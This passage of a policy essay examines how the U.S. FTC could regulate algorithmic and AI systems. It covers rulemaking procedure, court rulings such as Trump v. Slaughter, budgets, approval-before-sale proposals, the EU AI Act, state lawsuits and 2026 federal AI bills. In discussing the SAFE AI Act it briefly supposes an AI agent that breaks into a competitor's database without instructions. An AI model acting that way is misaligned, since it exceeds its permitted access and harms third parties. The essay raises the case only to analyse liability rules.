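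A rule could fix several weaknesses of the settlements. It would bind every company the FTC has authority over, companies could read it in advance, and the FTC could seek penalties for a first violation. A rule that required screening companies to compare dates of birth before reporting an arrest record would have covered RealPage and all its competitors.

Most federal agencies can make a rule by publishing a proposal, considering the public's comments and explaining their decision. For unfair or deceptive practices, the FTC has to follow a slower procedure named after the Magnuson-Moss Act of 1975. It first publishes an advance notice that describes the problem and asks for views. According to the law firm Jenner & Block (2022), the FTC then decides whether to propose specific rules, on which the public can comment again. Before proposing a rule, the agency must have reason to believe that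 the practice is widespread. It must also analyse the costs of an important rule and offer a hearing, at which opponents can sometimes cross-examine witnesses.

Congress added some of these steps in 1980, after a fight over advertising to children. In 1978 the FTC had proposed to ban all television advertisements aimed at children too young to understand them, and to restrict advertisements aimed at older children if they promoted the sugary foods worst for teeth. A *Washington Post* editorial accused the agency of becoming a "national nanny", a phrase that Fentonmiller used again in 2026 to attack the proposal on AI accuracy. Congress briefly let the FTC's funding lapse and barred it from using unfairness as the basis for a rule on children's advertising. The agency abandoned the proposal in 1981.

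The FTC can still make rules under this procedure. It published its first notice about fake reviews in November 2022 and had a final rule by August 2024. But that rule was narrow and dealt with a practice that hardly anyone defends.

The FTC's one attempt at a rule that might have covered automated decisions, the *Trade Regulation Rule on Commercial Surveillance and Data Security* (2022), was an advance notice about nearly everything companies do with personal data, from targeted advertising to the monitoring of employees. It described automated systems as a new source of discrimination in housing, employment and healthcare, and cited reports of hiring software that had learned to prefer men. The FTC asked how common algorithmic errors were and whether it should require companies to take specific steps to prevent them.

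The commissioners approved the notice by three votes to two. Within days, Hutnik, VanDruff and Burstein (2022), in *The FTC's Privacy Rulemaking*, correctly predicted that it was unlikely to lead to a rule soon. In August 2024 the FTC (2024) still listed it among its current projects as a "potential" rule, and the agency's *Semiannual Regulatory Agenda* (2025) used the same word. That year the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) included it among at least eleven Biden-era initiatives that it wanted the FTC to eliminate. The FTC's *Regulatory Agenda* (2026), published in August, omits the project. The FTC does not appear to have withdrawn the project formally, but has plainly stopped work on it. In January 2026 Christopher Mufarrige, the head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, said there was "no appetite for anything AI-related" among the agency's planned rules, according to Bloomberg Law's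 *FTC to Avoid AI Regs, Focus on Kids' Privacy, Sparing Rulemaking* (2026).

The present commissioners object to rulemaking more generally. In its *Statement of Regulatory Priorities* (2026), the FTC calls itself "a cop on the beat" and promises that any necessary rules will be narrow. It is also rescinding a 2023 policy statement on biometric information, such as face scans, which it now considers broader than the law allows. That statement, published seven months before the FTC sued Rite Aid, is one of the few general accounts retailers have of how the agency judged facial recognition.

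Courts have given the FTC another reason for caution. In February 2026 it formally removed three recent rules that judges had struck down, two of them on procedural grounds. One appeals court threw out a rule on car dealers' sales tactics because the FTC had skipped a required advance notice. Another threw out a rule on hard-to-cancel subscriptions because the agency had not published an early analysis of costs. Companies fighting a rule on algorithms would look for similar mistakes.

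### Major questions and the end of deference

The third rule, a ban on nearly all agreements that stop workers from joining a competitor, raised a more basic question about the FTC's authority. The agency proposed it in January 2023, received more than 26,000 comments and made it final in May 2024. That August a federal judge in Florida blocked it for one company because he thought it probably involved a "major question", for which *West Virginia v. EPA* requires clear authorization from Congress. Five days later a judge in Texas blocked it nationwide, finding that the FTC had no power to make binding rules about unfair competition.

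Opponents of a broad rule on algorithms could also make the major questions argument. Such a rule would affect most of the economy, and Congress has debated national privacy and AI laws for years without passing one. *NetChoice Comment for the Record*, which Huddleston submitted to the FTC for a technology trade association, raised concerns that the agency had overstepped its authority with its 2022 proposal.

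The FTC has a good answer to part of this objection. The ban on non-compete agreements relied on a vague rulemaking clause, but the 1975 Act expressly authorises rules that define unfair or deceptive practices. A modest rule, such as one on comparing dates of birth, is hardly an extraordinary use of that power. The answer is much less convincing for a rule that set acceptable error rates for every hiring, lending and pricing system in the country. An individual lawsuit is safer than either kind of rule because the FTC does not have to claim a general power to regulate an industry, although judges may still be wary if the legal theory is new.

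The FTC also lost an advantage in court in 2024, when the Supreme Court ended general deference to agencies' interpretations of ambiguous laws in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. The effect on rules may be limited, because the Court accepted that Congress can give an agency discretion, as Congress did when it let the FTC define unfair practices. When the FTC sues without relying on a rule, it has to persuade the judge that its interpretation of the law is the best one.

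The Supreme Court has said that an agency's view may be especially useful to judges if the agency has held it consistently over time. The FTC has held a consistent view on careless data security for two decades, but it reversed its view on biased decisions in less than four years.

### The President's power to dismiss commissioners

The most important recent change to the agency began in March 2025, when President Trump dismissed its only two Democratic commissioners, Alvaro Bedoya and Rebecca Slaughter, whose 2021 paper is the fullest case for using Section 5 on algorithms. He told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The 1914 Act allowed a president to remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and Trump alleged none of these. Slaughter sued and won in the district court, but the Supreme Court ruled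 against her 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026.

Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the President alone, so the President must be able to dismiss anyone who exercises it for him. The FTC writes binding rules, decides cases in its own tribunal and sues companies in federal court, and Roberts considered all of this executive work. The Court had upheld the commissioners' protection from dismissal in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* in 1935 because it saw the FTC's work as partly legislative and partly judicial. Roberts overruled what was left of that decision. He left open whether the Federal Reserve, the central bank, might be different.

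Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting with two colleagues, relied on ninety years of precedent and on Congress's aim in 1914 of "a continuous policy" that did not change with each president. She pointed out that the agency's other safeguards depend on commissioners' protection from dismissal. The law still allows no more than three commissioners from one party, but a president can now dismiss everyone from the other party and leave the seats empty. The FTC has had only two commissioners, both Republicans, for most of 2026.

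Roberts's main practical argument was that when officials use their power badly, voters should know "whom to blame—and whom to fire". He added that an agency insulated from the President is not free of politics, because it tends to become more subservient to Congress. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who joined the majority and also wrote separately, observed that even technical experts usually have to choose between competing values.

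This argument is strong for algorithms. Expertise cannot settle how many innocent shoppers a store may stop for each thief it catches, or how much accuracy a lender should give up to narrow a gap between groups. There is a good case that someone voters can remove should make those choices. A president can also act faster and coordinate several agencies if AI agents cause serious damage, and can no longer blame an independent commission for doing nothing.

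But people choose a president on many issues, and very few will vote on how the FTC treats tenant screening. Accountability to the President also has drawbacks when the agency is deciding whether a particular company broke the law. Whether GoDaddy left its servers unpatched is a question of fact, and the answer should not depend on its relations with the White House. Gorsuch shared some of this concern, warning that a business out of favour with the ruling party might escape one agency's investigation only to face an FTC rule against one of its longstanding practices. An AI developer whose chatbot offends a president could be in that position, while one with friends in the White House might expect gentler treatment.

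It is harder to say how much volatility the ruling itself adds, because the agency's priorities had already shifted between administrations, as Sotomayor conceded. A new president could always name the chair, and the president's party usually gained a majority soon afterwards. Ferguson had dissented from the Rytr order in 2024, and a Republican majority would probably have set it aside even if two Democrats had voted to keep it. Branch (2026), in *The Federal Trade Commission After Trump v. Slaughter*, notes that the FTC released its AI accuracy statement within days of the ruling and that the statement closely follows the administration's wider AI agenda. But the President had ordered the statement six months earlier, so the ruling did not cause it. In February 2025, he had also required independent agencies to submit important rules to the White House for review.

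Some of the FTC's work continued after the Democrats left. According to Mondaq, the agency's leaders said in 2025 that they were moving away from novel uses of Section 5, but the agency remained active on data security, AI and children's privacy. Commissioners of both parties had already agreed on the work that survived.

The clearest loss is dissent within the agency. When Ferguson ended five requests for public comment in January 2025, including one on surveillance pricing, Bedoya accused him of shutting out the American people, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Pulls Five Biden-Era Actions From Public Comment* (2025). Outsiders also learned much of what they know about the weaknesses of the FTC's theories from commissioners who voted against them, including Ohlhausen, Phillips and Ferguson himself. Nobody inside the agency wrote a dissent when the two remaining commissioners renounced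 discrimination claims in August 2026.

A twenty-year consent order spans five presidential terms. A company that signs one now has more reason to hope that a future president will have it lifted, and less reason to treat its competitors' orders as a guide to the law. Solove and Hartzog's comparison with common law holds only if each Commission treats the work of earlier Commissions as something close to precedent. Commissioners can still do that after the ruling, but it removes a protection for those who want to.

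### Staff and budget

Congress gave the FTC $383.6 million for the 2026 fiscal year, enough for 1,100 full-time posts, according to National Law Review's *FTC Submits Budget Request for FY 2027* (2026). The agency had about the same number of staff in 2012. The FTC's own *Fiscal Year 2026 Congressional Budget Justification* had proposed a reduction of $42.1 million, which accounts for the whole cut from the year before.

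In its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Justification*, the FTC asks for a larger budget of $426.7 million and 1,183 posts, 583 of them for consumer protection. The consumer protection staff would also have to deal with robocalls, scams, children's privacy and a new law on intimate images published without consent. Their half of the budget would be about $214 million, roughly three weeks of Match Group's revenue. Ferguson told MLex (2026) that the agency needed the increase for expensive lawsuits and to hire antitrust economists, lawyers and paralegals. Neither the lawsuits nor the new staff would be much help in checking whether an AI developer's test results support its claims.

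An agency of this size can investigate a few companies thoroughly, but it cannot routinely inspect thousands of scoring systems.

### Approval before sale

In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), the lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed a new federal agency modelled on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which generally does not let a company sell a new drug until trials have shown that it is safe and works. The new agency would sort algorithms by how dangerous and how hard to understand they are. It would leave most of them alone, set standards for some, and require the riskiest to pass trials before anyone could sell them.

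The main advantage of Tutt's system is that the developer has to produce the evidence. Rite Aid never measured how often its alerts were wrong, and the FTC had to reconstruct the error rate years later from incomplete records. Under Tutt's system, the vendor could not have sold the software until it had measured that rate.

Software is harder to approve than a drug because it changes constantly and behaves differently in different places. Rite Aid's facial recognition software might have passed a trial with good photographs and still failed with the company's blurry ones. To deal with constant changes in medical software, Congress has allowed the FDA to approve a plan for future changes along with the product. Dealing with differences between places requires checks on the user as well as the seller. Approval also delays useful products and favours large companies that can afford trials, so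 it makes most sense for systems that can do serious and irreversible harm.

### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act falls between approval and lawsuits. It lists high-risk uses, including hiring, credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance. A company that supplies a system for these uses must manage its risks, check the quality of its data, keep records and allow for human oversight. In most cases the supplier assesses its own compliance, so this check is much weaker than approval by an official. A supplier that breaches these duties can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, even if it has not broken an earlier order.

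The Act covers several decisions that Section 5 does not, including those made by banks and public authorities. But it does not clearly cover a private landlord's check of criminal records, so someone in Davone Jackson's position might gain little from it. It also requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and leaves the detail to technical standards, which creates a problem similar to the one with "reasonable" security.

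The high-risk duties were postponed largely because those standards were late. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2027 and August 2028. The FTC, by contrast, acted against Rite Aid in 2023 under wording from 1938, so a detailed law passed in advance does not necessarily protect people sooner than an old, general one.

### State lawsuits

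Every American state has a law against deceptive business practices, and many also ban unfair ones. These laws resemble Section 5 but are often stronger. Many let the state seek penalties for a first violation (up to $10,000 per violation in Texas), and most let consumers sue.

In 2024 Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals software for summarising patients' records. The state alleged that Pieces had no good basis for claiming that its software made severe errors less than once in 100,000 uses. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid nothing. This was an ordinary substantiation case that the FTC could have brought.

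Massachusetts has gone further than the FTC is now willing to go. In 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay the state $2.5 million over software that had scored applicants partly by the average default rate at their college. The state's attorney general said that this disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants and that Earnest had not tested for it. The FTC had raised a similar concern about lenders and historically Black colleges in its 2022 notice, but it never wrote the rule.

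Tenants have used other laws to challenge screening algorithms. Mary Louis, a Massachusetts woman whose rental application was rejected because of a low score from the screening company SafeRent, joined a class action that relied partly on fair housing law. SafeRent settled in 2024 for about $2.3 million. It also agreed that for five years it would not score applicants who use housing vouchers unless an outside expert had validated the score. This condition is close to the audit requirement an FTC order might contain, and the tenants also received money.

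States can keep working when the FTC changes direction, and fifty attorneys general are more likely than two commissioners to include someone interested in a new problem. The drawbacks are uneven protection and the cost of complying with many different laws. The federal government may also try to stop the states from acting. In its proposal on AI accuracy, the FTC asserts that Section 5 can override some state AI laws, although, as Branch points out, the agency admits that the FTC Act doesn't expressly say so.

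### A new federal regulator

In 2026, members of Congress made three major proposals on the most advanced AI models, and none had become law by early December. *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 article in the publication Transformer, reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have it evaluate models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

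Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to Tutt's idea, because it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. The liability rule would settle much of the uncertainty about an agent that breaks into a competitor's database without instructions, but most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start.

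| | When it acts | Standard | Who needs what evidence | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 5 | Usually after a complaint or accident | Deception or unfairness | The FTC must prove a violation | Usually none for a first violation |
| Tutt's agency | Before sale, for the riskiest systems | Safe and effective | The developer must prove it in trials | A ban on sale without approval |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Before sale and during use, from late 2027 | Listed duties, including "appropriate" accuracy | The supplier must document compliance | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
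| State lawsuits | Usually after a complaint or accident | Like Section 5, sometimes broader | The state or the consumer must prove a violation | Often available for a first violation |
| 2026 federal bills | Before release under the MONITOR Act | No binding federal safety standards in the FRONTIER Act | Government evaluations of models | Power to block a model, and liability to third parties under the SAFE AI Act |

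These bills would be most useful against a rare disaster caused by a very capable model, which is where Section 5 is weakest. They would do little for people whom simpler software misjudges, such as Davone Jackson, to whom RealPage attributed a stranger's arrest record.

A regulator in the Commerce Department would answer to the President, as the FTC now does, so none of the bills would restore the independence the FTC has lost. If Congress wants a policy to outlast a change of president, it would do better to write specific duties into the statute. The accuracy requirement in the Fair Credit Reporting Act has been in force since the early 1970s, and commissioners cannot vote to set it aside.
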